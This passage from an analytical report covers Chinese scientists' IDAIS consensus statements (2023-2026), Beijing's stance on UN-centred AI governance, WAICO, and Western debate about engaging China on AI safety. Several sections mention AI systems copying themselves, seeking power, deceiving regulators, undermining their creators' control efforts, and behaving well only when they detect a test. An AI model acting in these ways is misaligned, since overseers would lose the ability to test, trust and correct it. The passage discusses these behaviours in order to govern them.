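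Only the letter that Zeng signed in late October explicitly calls for a treaty. Its signatories wanted governments to develop and ratify one that would prevent an unchecked escalation in AI capabilities, and they suggested four components. Countries would agree on a limit to the computing power used to train any single model, and would lower it over time because better algorithms get more capability from the same computing power. A joint laboratory, modelled on the particle physics centre CERN, would pool resources for safety research. Countries would have access to safe models through an API, which lets people use a model without holding a copy of it, so they would have less reason to race to build their own. An international commission would monitor compliance.

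These components depend on one another. Countries that are behind would get nothing in return for staying behind if the ceiling came without access to models. Without monitoring, it would mostly restrain honest parties. The letter leaves the hardest matters for negotiation, above all where to set the ceiling and what inspectors may see.

In 2023, the other Chinese signatories endorsed national regulation with some form of international coordination. A government could introduce every measure on the Ditchley list except the joint shutdown capacity without signing an agreement with another state. It would be wrong to cite Yao, Zhang or Xue as having asked for a treaty that year, although the later IDAIS statements brought them much closer to doing so.

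### Beijing, March 2024: five red lines

At Ditchley the scientists had asked for red lines without naming any. In Beijing, five months later, they named five, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- An AI system should not be capable of copying or improving itself unless people explicitly approve and help. The rule covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
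- No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

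The other rules depend on the rule on deception, because regulators cannot tell whether a model has broken any rule if they cannot trust its behaviour in tests. Yao discussed deception again a year later.

The rule on copying is the easiest to apply, since an evaluator can test whether a model is able to copy itself. The others depend on words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". Almost any useful assistant for biologists increases somebody's ability a little, and the scientists did not set a threshold. They acknowledged this gap indirectly by calling for methods to make the red lines testable before any model approaches them.

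The scientists also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross a red line. International auditors would judge whether each country's regulations met a common standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. The scientists asked for multilateral institutions and agreements "with enforcement mechanisms", which amounts to asking for a treaty. Yao, Zhang, Xue and Fu Ying signed the statement. The audits fit badly with the Chinese government's insistence that each country regulate according to its own conditions, because outsiders would be judging Chinese law.

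Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, also signed, so some Chinese developers were now on record. When the scientists presented the red lines the next day, Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The account does not quote the officials, and expressing enthusiasm at a private meeting commits them to little.

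### Venice, September 2024: emergencies and verification

The third meeting dealt with enforcement. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the scientists proposed three things.

They asked first for emergency preparedness. Each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. Governments would commit to registering models, reporting incidents, agreeing on tripwires (danger signs that trigger a pre-arranged response) and drawing up contingency plans. Governments could do much of this without settling how soon dangerous systems will arrive, so these measures are easier to agree on than a limit on development.

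They also proposed a "safety assurance framework", with stricter checks for more capable models. A model well below a red line would need only limited testing. One that passed an early-warning threshold would need a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already write such cases. Nobody knew how to write one for a highly advanced AI system because, as the signatories acknowledged, the necessary science did not exist yet. Taken literally, the rule would block the release of such a system until researchers had developed that science.

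The last proposal was for research on verification, or ways for one party to check that another keeps an agreement. States would begin by checking the claims of their own developers and might later check one another's, including declarations of large training runs. The scientists mentioned independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted several governments and philanthropists to pay for the research, so that no country would have to trust tools a rival had designed.

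A treaty on AI would probably depend more on verification than on any other issue in these texts. Xiao Xi, a scholar of international relations at Jilin University, notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no legally binding system for verifying compliance, and that rivalry between the great powers weakens the trust that would have to take its place. In the same essay, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises, she adds that AI governance has no specialised binding treaty, only documents that consist mainly of principles. An AI treaty without inspections would have the same weakness as the convention, and it would cover a technology that companies are developing much faster.

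The signatories asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation separate from their competition over AI capabilities. Zhang Ya-Qin said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had used such statements as a reference in making policy.

### Shanghai, July 2025: deception in existing models

Earlier IDAIS statements treated loss of control as a future danger. The signatories in Shanghai wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, took this as a sign of greater urgency.

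Evaluators can also check this claim, unlike a forecast about superintelligence. A model that misleads its testers in an experiment has shown a tendency that would be dangerous in a more capable system, but the experiment does not show whether that model could escape from people who were trying to stop it.

The scientists asked developers to evaluate safety thoroughly before release and to monitor systems afterwards. They also wanted more research on systems that are safe by design, rather than made safe at the end. In Shanghai they called for red lines around what an AI must never do, whereas several of the Beijing red lines had concerned what a system is able to do. They said the new lines must be verifiable, with an international body to coordinate standards.

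Companies will find a rule about behaviour easier to accept than a rule about ability, because it lets them keep a capable model that does not misuse its abilities. But it gives less protection against the problem on the agenda. A model that can copy itself, but behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, would satisfy a rule about behaviour even though it would break a rule about ability.

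### London, April 2026: attacks by people

The fifth dialogue met at the Royal Society in London and turned mostly to misuse. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang Ya-Qin founded, published the statement in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories predicted that within a year, groups and individuals with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities, and thought some damage was already likely. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

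The signatories asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They wanted a "legal compact" to set these levels because they no longer thought voluntary commitments were enough. Defenders would get access to new models first so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. For biology, the signatories wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and graded oversight similar to the safety levels used for biological laboratories.

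They thought delay was especially important for open-weight models, whose parameters are published, because developers cannot recall them. They also recommended removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from these models' training data, but admitted that this would only slow the spread of that knowledge. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so the Chinese signatories were recommending restrictions that would heavily affect firms in their own country.

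The statement mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the later dangers that the trouble in cybersecurity should warn people about. This change of emphasis makes political sense because neither Washington nor Beijing wants criminals to be able to shut down a power grid, and an agreement against such attackers need not limit what either government builds for itself. The statement names the United States and China in particular as responsible for coordination. It asks each to develop its own capacity to evaluate models, a more modest request than the 2024 call for international audits.

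### Experts with other priorities

Zeng has continued to work for international limits through a body closer to the Chinese state. In November 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. About 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed. They proposed a system centred on the UN, with joint restrictions on using AI in sensitive weapons fields, shared early-warning tools, and emergency protocols under which countries would suspend risky experiments and stop the deployment of dangerous models.

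That same month another state-linked institution reached a cooler judgement. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a 58-page report on AI safety in which it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Concordia AI describes the result:

| Priority | CAICT's reasoning or example |
|---|---|
| High | Severe and likely risks that already appear in current systems |
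| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries: less severe, but likely, and the technology is mature |
| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI: very severe, but unlikely soon, and the technology is immature |
| Low | For example, uses of AI that are still at the trial stage |

CAICT recommended long-term monitoring of loss-of-control risk and technical preparation for it, and listed models' resistance to alignment among the risks at the frontier. The report's four authors follow foreign research closely, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding observes in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, so the ranking does not come from ignorance of that work. He gives their affiliations as CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, so people whose job is to deal with present-day harms helped produce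 the ranking.

There is a reasonable case for CAICT's order, since regulators have limited staff, chatbots leak data now, and a test for a system that nobody has built may measure the wrong thing. However, two of the three criteria, likelihood and maturity, give low scores to severe risks from immature technology. Those risks rise in the ranking only when the technology is nearly ready, by which time the necessary research may be years behind. The London signatories argued instead for preparing before a capability emerges. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, because CAICT's ranking is less worrying to someone who expects AGI in thirty years than to someone who expects it in five.

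Some people belong to both camps. Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute, and his colleague Hu Naying signed the Shanghai statement in July, four months before CAICT published its ranking. They may not have changed their minds, since someone can believe that some models already undermine human control in experiments and still think a real loss of control is unlikely for some years. But people's signatures on a joint statement may not reflect their institution's priorities.

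Liu Chong, of the state think tank CICIR, differs from the IDAIS scientists in preferring graded response levels to fixed red lines, a position he took in September 2026. In a crisis, fixed lines require governments to decide whether a system has crossed one, and the Ditchley statement calls for immediate shutdown if it has. A developer or government with a valuable model would therefore have a strong incentive to argue that wording such as "substantially" or "unduly" does not apply. Graded levels let officials respond to a minor incident with a modest step, such as a warning or closer monitoring, and keep drastic steps for worse cases.

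A graded system can delay the strictest response. Rivals may spend a crisis arguing over whether an incident belongs to the second level or the third, and a model that copies itself across the internet may leave no time to move up through the levels. Liu's preference for grades is closer to the IDAIS position than it appears, since the Venice scientists had already proposed early-warning thresholds with stricter duties above them. Governments could use grades for most incidents and absolutely prohibit a few behaviours, such as self-copying.

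Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that superintelligent systems could threaten human existence and that China's State Council should therefore have legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. This would be a domestic version of the shutdown that the Ditchley signatories wanted. Zhou admits that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

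### A small and selected group

Few people signed these statements. The lists that IDAIS publishes for its first four meetings give the following numbers, counting as Chinese those who work at Chinese institutions, together with Fu Ying:

| Statement | Signatories | Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, 2023 | 19 | 4 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 13 |
| Venice, 2024 | 32 | 12 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 |

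These 44 Chinese signatures come from only 25 people, because many signed more than once. Only Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed all four, and both signed again in London, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Zeng signed the first three but is not on the Shanghai list.

The same few people appear in other initiatives. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse of Concordia AI hold five of the fourteen seats on the steering committee named in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Yao, Zeng and Tse also signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, an appeal about AI and the life sciences from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. The number of statements suggests a growing Chinese movement, but the Chinese participants number only a few dozen, with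 Tsinghua heavily represented.

Even fewer people came from companies that build large models: Zhang Peng and Li Hang in Beijing, Tang Jie of Zhipu in Venice, and Zhu Yibo of the start-up Stepfun in Shanghai. Nobody signed any of the first four statements as a representative of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu or DeepSeek.

The organisers invited people who were willing to spend several days discussing extreme risks, and those who disagreed with the result did not have to sign. The signatories are therefore probably more worried than the average Chinese AI researcher. But the signatures could also understate concern, because a researcher at a state laboratory may share the signatories' fears and still see no benefit in signing a document with foreigners. Only an anonymous survey of randomly chosen Chinese researchers could show how common these views are. The signatures do show that some of the country's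 most senior computer scientists hold these views and are free to state them in public.

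## The Chinese government's position on international AI governance

The Chinese government's position, which officials have repeated with small changes, is that AI must stay under human control and that every country has an equal right to develop and use it. Officials say governments should make the rules at the United Nations, with developing countries present, and that no group of states should use safety as a reason to hold others back. The government has not asked for a treaty limiting the training of AI models in any of its main statements since 2023.

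There is a good argument for the Chinese government's view that all countries should help write the rules for AI. Most countries do not build frontier models, but a model that escaped control, or helped someone make a pathogen, could kill their citizens too. Without them, the rules will come from the few countries that lead the field and profit from it. Those countries may sincerely call an export ban a safety measure even though it also protects their own companies, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive matters more. Governments also have little reason to follow rules they expect to keep their countries poor.

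China is one of the two leading AI powers and the main target of American limits on chip sales, so it would gain from the principles it recommends. The same argument would probably be more persuasive coming from a small neutral state. China's interest is a reason to look closely at what its officials have proposed, though it does not make the principles wrong.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023

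Xi Jinping announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum for the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Zhang Jun had already given the Security Council many of its principles in July. In the full text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the government was more specific on several points:

- All countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system".
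- China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain.
- Governments should test AI according to its level of risk, and developers should ensure that it always remains under human control.
- Countries should work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists and organised criminals.
- Companies that supply AI abroad should respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to and obey their laws.
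- China supports discussions at the UN about establishing an international institution to govern AI.

The words "social system" matter to a one-party state because they rule out making democracy a condition of access to the technology. The sovereignty clause is stronger in Chinese than in English, because the ministry's English version omits a phrase telling suppliers to accept other countries' legal jurisdiction. Wang (2026) quotes the phrase in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. Taken literally, the phrase would expose Chinese companies to African courts as well as American companies to Chinese ones.

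Two of the government's requests are hard to reconcile. It wanted developers to release AI to the public under open-source terms, and it wanted AI that people can review, monitor and trace. Nobody can do this for every copy of an open-weight model, and the government did not say which aim should take priority if such a model turned out to be dangerous.

### Ding Xuexiang at Davos, January 2025

Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Party's highest body, the Politburo Standing Committee, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. His prepared address, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (Ding, 2025), dealt mostly with trade and the Chinese economy. In it, he mentioned AI as an opportunity and as a source of a widening gap between rich and poor countries, but said nothing about AI getting out of control.

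Ding made his well-known remarks afterwards, in answer to a question. According to the official summary, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025), he compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver would not dare accelerate without knowing that the brakes worked. He said that China would not engage in "excessive international competition". He warned that if countries fell into a disorderly race, AI would become a "gray rhino", an obvious but neglected danger.

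Ding, like the scientists at Ditchley Park, was treating the race itself as a danger. But his comparison with a car means that good brakes let the driver go faster, which does not support driving more slowly.

He also argued that the UN could be trusted because, in his view, it had managed nuclear safety and biosecurity effectively. These precedents support China's case less than he implied. The Biological Weapons Convention lacks binding verification, as Xiao Xi noted. Nuclear governance does have inspectors, but its terms are unequal. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states, including China, may keep nuclear weapons, while the other members promise never to acquire them in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. A similar treaty on AI might work, but it would give a few countries a right that it denied to the rest, contrary to the Initiative's principle of equal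 rights.

### The Action Plan and the organisation in Shanghai

The World AI Conference, held in Shanghai every July, is China's main venue for announcements on international AI governance. The 2025 conference produced a 13-point plan, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Most of the points concern development: data centres, clean power, high-quality data, open-source communities, and AI in farming, schools and hospitals. Only the tenth is chiefly about safety. It covers risk assessment, stricter management of riskier systems, sharing information about threats, emergency response, and more research into how models work.

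On safety, the plan is more practical than the Initiative. It includes platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments, so that a model tested in one country would not need the same test in another. It also partly addresses the open-source problem by proposing safety guidelines for open-source communities, but does not specify what the guidelines would contain. The plan omits the Initiative's complaint about exclusive groups and its phrase about human control, using only the vaguer word "controllability".

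Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) considers the plan's status weak because the conference issued it, not the central government, and nobody named an agency to carry it out. That gap partly closed on 17 July 2026, when the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and other departments issued an action plan for international cooperation on AI. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists data, computing power, open-source development and applications among the new plan's eight areas. The new plan has powerful sponsors, but they are mainly responsible for economic growth.

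Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the 2025 conference. Official media said it would aim to promote cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate governance better. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia and Cuba among the reported founders, but no major Western democracy. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended.

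WAICO is based in Shanghai and invokes the principles of the UN Charter, but it is independent of the UN. Ten days before the signing, the UN held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, open to all UN members. The Dialogue is one of the two UN bodies that China had endorsed in the 2025 plan. Guterres was also promoting a global fund to give poorer countries skills, data and affordable computing power, which is close to what WAICO offers. By the summer of 2026, WAICO had members and a building but no substantive work programme, so there was little evidence of whether it would add to the UN's work or compete with it.

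### Xi's speech of July 2026

On 17 July 2026, Xi opened the conference himself for the first time. His address, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), is the most authoritative Chinese statement on AI governance since the Initiative. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also said that governments must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control".

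Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Germany, wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that Xi's speech contained his first known reference to loss of control in connection with AI specifically. In January he had used similar language about future technologies in general. She was less sure what he meant. In Chinese policy, "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or technology that does not depend on foreigners. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech defined human control broadly, to include preserving people's judgement and power in a world full of AI. Xi also distinguished risks inherent in AI from secondary ones, which Arcesati took as a hint that he might be worried about flaws in the models themselves.

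Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, gave two reasons for the new emphasis. The first is that Chinese models are now close to the frontier, so officials can no longer treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as a problem only for other countries. The second is that a government that wants to lead has to show foreigners that it shares their concerns. Both reasons are plausible, and either would lead officials to give the same speech.

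Right after the passage on human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He was almost certainly alluding to the American chip controls. MIRI includes Xi's words on control in its collection of encouraging statements but stops before this sentence. The omission matters because Xi presented the two ideas together. He wants safeguards against dangerous AI, but he does not want the United States to deny the technology to countries it considers a threat.

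Xi's wording on the UN was weaker than his officials' had been. Ding had wanted the UN to play a central role, and the 2025 plan called it the "main channel" for digital governance. Xi asked countries to "recognize the important role of the United Nations" and did not mention a UN institution to govern AI. He may have had less reason to emphasize the UN while celebrating the launch of WAICO, which he called a milestone in the history of AI. His specific promises were to developing countries: 5,000 places in training programmes over five years, new cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

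### What "an international institution to govern AI" could mean

The Chinese government has come closest to what the scientists asked for in the 2023 Initiative. The cautiously worded text supports only discussions about establishing an institution within the UN framework to coordinate efforts on major issues of AI development, security and governance. Concordia AI found it unclear at the time what kind of institution China would accept, beyond one under UN auspices that included many developing countries.

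Read in its weakest sense, the phrase could describe a forum where governments talk and scientists report to them. The UN now provides this through the Global Dialogue and its scientific panel. If Beijing wanted nothing more, that might explain why neither the 2025 plan nor Xi's speech repeated the idea of a governing institution.

A stronger version would set standards for testing dangerous models, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets standards for nuclear safety. Graylin and colleagues report that several people at the 2026 conference raised this idea approvingly and unprompted. They spoke privately, so their approval is not government policy, although the 2025 plan's platforms for recognising safety assessments have a similar aim. Such a body would not need inspectors, because laboratories could run the same tests in their own countries and accept one another's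 results, provided that they trusted one another not to falsify them.

Little in the Initiative supports the strongest version, a regulator that could enter a data centre, examine a training run and order a company to stop it. The Initiative calls for decisions by consensus, a gradual approach and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Under a consensus rule, any member could block a decision to limit its own companies, and a government could describe almost any refusal as a difference in policy.

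The treaty letter that Zeng Yi signed that same month went much further:

| | UN institution in the 2023 Initiative | WAICO, founded July 2026 | Scientists' treaty letter, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Potentially every country | 29 founding signatories | Countries that ratify the treaty |
| Limits on training | None | None among its stated goals | A ceiling on computing power, lowered over time |
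| Enforcement | None described | None among its stated goals | A commission that monitors compliance |
| Benefits for countries without frontier AI | A greater voice and help with building capacity | Training and access to data and computing power | Access to safe models |

The membership row shows a difficulty for both sides. A treaty that limits training could begin with the few countries that can train frontier models, which would make it quicker to negotiate. But China has objected to small groups of states making rules for everyone, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would include only two. China could defend such an agreement by saying that it bound only those two countries, but that defence would fail if they then restricted what everyone else may build.

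UN membership would not solve the problem of enforcement. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but China and the United States, as permanent members, could each veto any against themselves. A treaty would have a similar weakness at first, because neither country has to ratify it. Once both had ratified it, though, each would have accepted a definite ceiling, which the Initiative would not set, and someone would check compliance.

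### Why Beijing objects to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, published an essay asking AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called on all parties to promote the open and inclusive development of AI.

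Xinhua, the state news agency, presented Guo's words as a response to the calls to slow AI development, but Guo did not say that development should continue at full speed or that China would refuse to slow down. Xinhua also left out the part of Amodei's essay that China had most reason to resent, which KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) includes. Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and asked the United States to keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation.

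From Beijing's perspective, this was an offer to slow down together while the United States kept China behind. The *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. That week the Chinese Commerce Ministry also rejected an accusation by American security agencies that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. Guo's answer therefore does not show how Beijing would respond to a proposed slowdown without chip restrictions.

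Beijing may still be reluctant. Chinese officials regard development as part of security, and the Initiative asks countries to emphasize both equally. Ding said at Davos that China develops AI mainly to transform its economy and improve its people's lives. In 2025, the State Council set a target of bringing AI into 70% of China's society and economy within two years, according to the China Media Project. Officials who have to meet that target will not welcome a pause.

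Chinese officials also describe the remedy for AI risk differently from people who want a slowdown. People who think nobody knows how to control a superintelligence will want developers to stop before they build one. Chinese officials talk about monitoring, graded controls, early warning and emergency response, all of which can operate while development continues. In 2023 Zhang Jun told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". In 2026 Xi wanted the "fine steed" of AI to gallop "with both speed and stability". Both men assumed that AI can be controlled while it develops quickly, an assumption that Zeng Yi disputes in the case of superintelligence.

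The appeal to developing countries is a weaker reason for refusing a slowdown. A limit on the largest training runs would not stop a hospital in Kenya from using AI to read X-rays, and few developing countries have a company that could reach the limit. Their equal right to use AI is compatible with limiting the most powerful models, especially if they receive access to safe ones. The objection is stronger for China itself, which would have to give up the chance to overtake the United States. That is an ordinary national interest, but Chinese officials seldom present it separately from the interests of the developing world.

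The US government has a corresponding worry about China. On the day Guo spoke, President Trump rejected calls for his administration to slow AI down, saying that a slowdown could allow China to surpass the United States.

### Influence, exports and control of information

Critics think the main purpose of China's position is to increase Chinese power. Alex Colville of the China Media Project traces this purpose to 2017, when the State Council's first comprehensive plan for AI put China's international standing ahead of security and economic growth among AI's benefits. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI could have a "lead goose effect", with China at the front of the formation and others following. Colville also cites an expert commentary according to which a recent CAC safety framework would win international trust and so make it easier for Chinese AI to expand abroad. Colville, who warned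 readers to expect "China first, not safety first", was responding to an article in *Nature* that urged other governments to join WAICO.

Kendra Schaefer, of the research firm Trivium China, argues in the DigiChina collection that countries that receive Chinese training, models and data centres may come to depend on Chinese technology, and that WAICO gives Beijing a way to encourage this. She adds that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology have not been very successful, and that she wants to see a broader range of members before believing in this one.

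Wang is more concerned with censorship, because foreign developers who build on Chinese models may inherit the political restrictions that Chinese regulators impose on chatbots. She cites a Ugandan chatbot, based on Alibaba's Qwen-3, that repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. She finds that the 2025 plan supports privacy but does not mention freedom of expression or access to information. The 2023 Initiative supports her concern, because in it China opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in other countries' "social systems". A government could apply those words to a foreign chatbot that gives an accurate account of the Tiananmen killings of 1989.

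Some of Wang's other evidence is weaker. She criticises China for not signing the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, but the Council is a European organisation, and a non-European government may have several reasons for not signing. China also refused to endorse statements on military AI in 2024 and 2026, though the United States declined to endorse the 2026 statement too. Although Wang says China gives little attention to groups outside government, both the Initiative and the 2025 plan invite companies and research institutes to take part. Neither document guarantees that such groups may criticise a state.

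In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), a reporter from Chinese state television asked about claims that China was courting developing countries in order to dominate AI. Lin replied that China opposes ideological divisions and technological blockades and wants developing countries to have more of the benefits of AI, but he did not deny that China would gain influence by helping them.

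Offers that extend China's influence are often useful to the countries that receive them. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, observed that most countries have no frontier laboratory and reasonably fear exclusion from an economy built on AI. A Chinese offer of training or cheap models has value to them whatever Beijing's motives are. In submissions to the UN's Geneva dialogue, governments gave priority to building capacity, while most non-governmental groups ranked safety first. Graylin, a technology specialist at Asia Society, concluded that the critics are right about China's intentions, but that what WAICO offers overlaps heavily with the UN's plans. He recommended that Western governments take part as observers and help with testing standards, because a boycott would leave the subject to China.

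This reply is stronger on exports and influence than on censorship. A country can accept training and still buy its models elsewhere, and local developers can try to remove political restrictions from an open-weight model, although Wang reports that some have failed. But a UN rule that gave each government full authority over AI within its borders would help censors even in countries that had never used a Chinese model. Western governments that want China's help with catastrophic risks would have to keep such a rule out of the agreement or accept it in return for that help.

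China may soon have to decide whether to apply the principle of equal access to its own AI models. In July 2026 Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, after meeting with companies about limiting foreigners' access to the most capable ones. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to stop publishing their models. There can be good safety reasons for keeping a dangerous model at home, but if Beijing did so, developing countries could make the same complaint about China that China makes about the United States. Chinese officials would then have to explain why their own restriction did not overstretch the concept of national security.

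## Western arguments for and against working with China on AI safety

Western politicians and researchers who take AI risk seriously disagree about how to deal with China. Some want China in the talks early because they think no agreement can work without it. Others see China as a rival and want to keep it at a distance. A third group wants the United States to secure its lead first and then negotiate from that position.

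### The British dispute of October 2023

The argument became public in Britain in the weeks before the Bletchley summit. Liz Truss, a former Conservative prime minister, wrote to Rishi Sunak asking him to reconsider China's invitation. She wanted Britain to work with its allies rather than with "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". Sunak kept the invitation, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage every leading AI power. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), a commentary from a British foreign policy institute, reports both positions.

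Truss could point to Sunak's own policies. That year a document from his government had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge". Britain had already kept the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G networks and, with its allies, had blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for a 2021 attack on Microsoft's email software. But the government document also left room for "open, constructive and predictable relations".

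Sunak also had a diplomatic motive. Several G7 leaders seemed likely to stay away, so Chatham House expected China's presence to make the summit more significant and strengthen Britain's claim to a leading role in AI governance. Britain would have wanted China there even if the talks were unlikely to make AI safer, though that doesn't make Sunak's safety argument wrong.

Oliver Dowden's remark about sessions for "like-minded countries" described a compromise in which China could attend only part of the summit. Each side of the British dispute gained something, since China endorsed a description of the risks and the allies kept their plans for testing models to themselves. But a dangerous Chinese model needs testing as much as an American one, so leaving China out of the testing agreement makes sense only if the tests would reveal secrets or if China would have refused anyway.

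Truss and Sunak were partly addressing different questions. Truss objected to the standing an invitation would give the Chinese government, while Sunak was concerned with what would make an AI policy work. Someone could agree with both and still have to decide which concern matters more.

### The case for engagement

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are probably the Western scientists most associated with working with China on AI safety. They helped convene the Ditchley Park meeting, where the attending scientists called for joint action because no country can protect itself alone from a system that copies itself abroad.

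The reason to include China in particular is its share of the industry. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article, puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at about 5%. On these figures, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover about nine-tenths of that computing power.

An agreement among Western countries alone would cover nearly as much computing power as one that included China, but it would leave out the developers closest behind the Americans. Yusuf Mahmood, who testified to the US House committee on China in April 2026, said that people generally considered China's frontier AI to be about seven months behind America's. If Western developers stopped and Chinese developers carried on, the Chinese might catch up within a year.

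Contact may also prevent each side from misreading the other. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that if China's leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might fear a permanent American advantage and move against Taiwan, strike at American interests or interfere with American AI projects. That belief could be false, because companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate how close they are. Scientists who know each other could correct some such errors, though a leader who expects deception may not believe them.

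Engagement also requires a willing partner, and MIRI compiled its memo of Chinese statements to show that China is one. MIRI claims that China has consistently signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. It cites sources ranging from Xi Jinping's speeches to an April 2025 article by Xiao Qian, a deputy director at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, who argued for building trust between the two countries to address existential risk.

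The memo gives good evidence that China would consider an American proposal, which makes it most useful against people who say there is no point in asking. Its evidence that China would accept what MIRI wants is much weaker, because a government can favour a "global governance framework" without being willing to stop a training run or admit an inspector.

*The Korea Times* article proposes that developers first slow down, to gain time to build checks against secret development, independent tests of dangerous capabilities, and joint monitoring of incidents. Laboratories would then make voluntary pledges to one another, followed by binding rules and an international body to enforce them. The early steps may be harder than they look. According to the same article, nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model calls for extra caution, but they have no common benchmark.

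### How a safety dialogue can do harm

Supporters of engagement have also considered its risks. In a report published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy the day before the 2023 Bletchley summit, Guest and colleagues offer guidance to people who organise unofficial meetings of Chinese and American experts. They recommend such meetings because the discussions could spread concern about AI safety and an understanding of it, and could help make formal cooperation possible, as networks of experts seem to have done for nuclear arms control.

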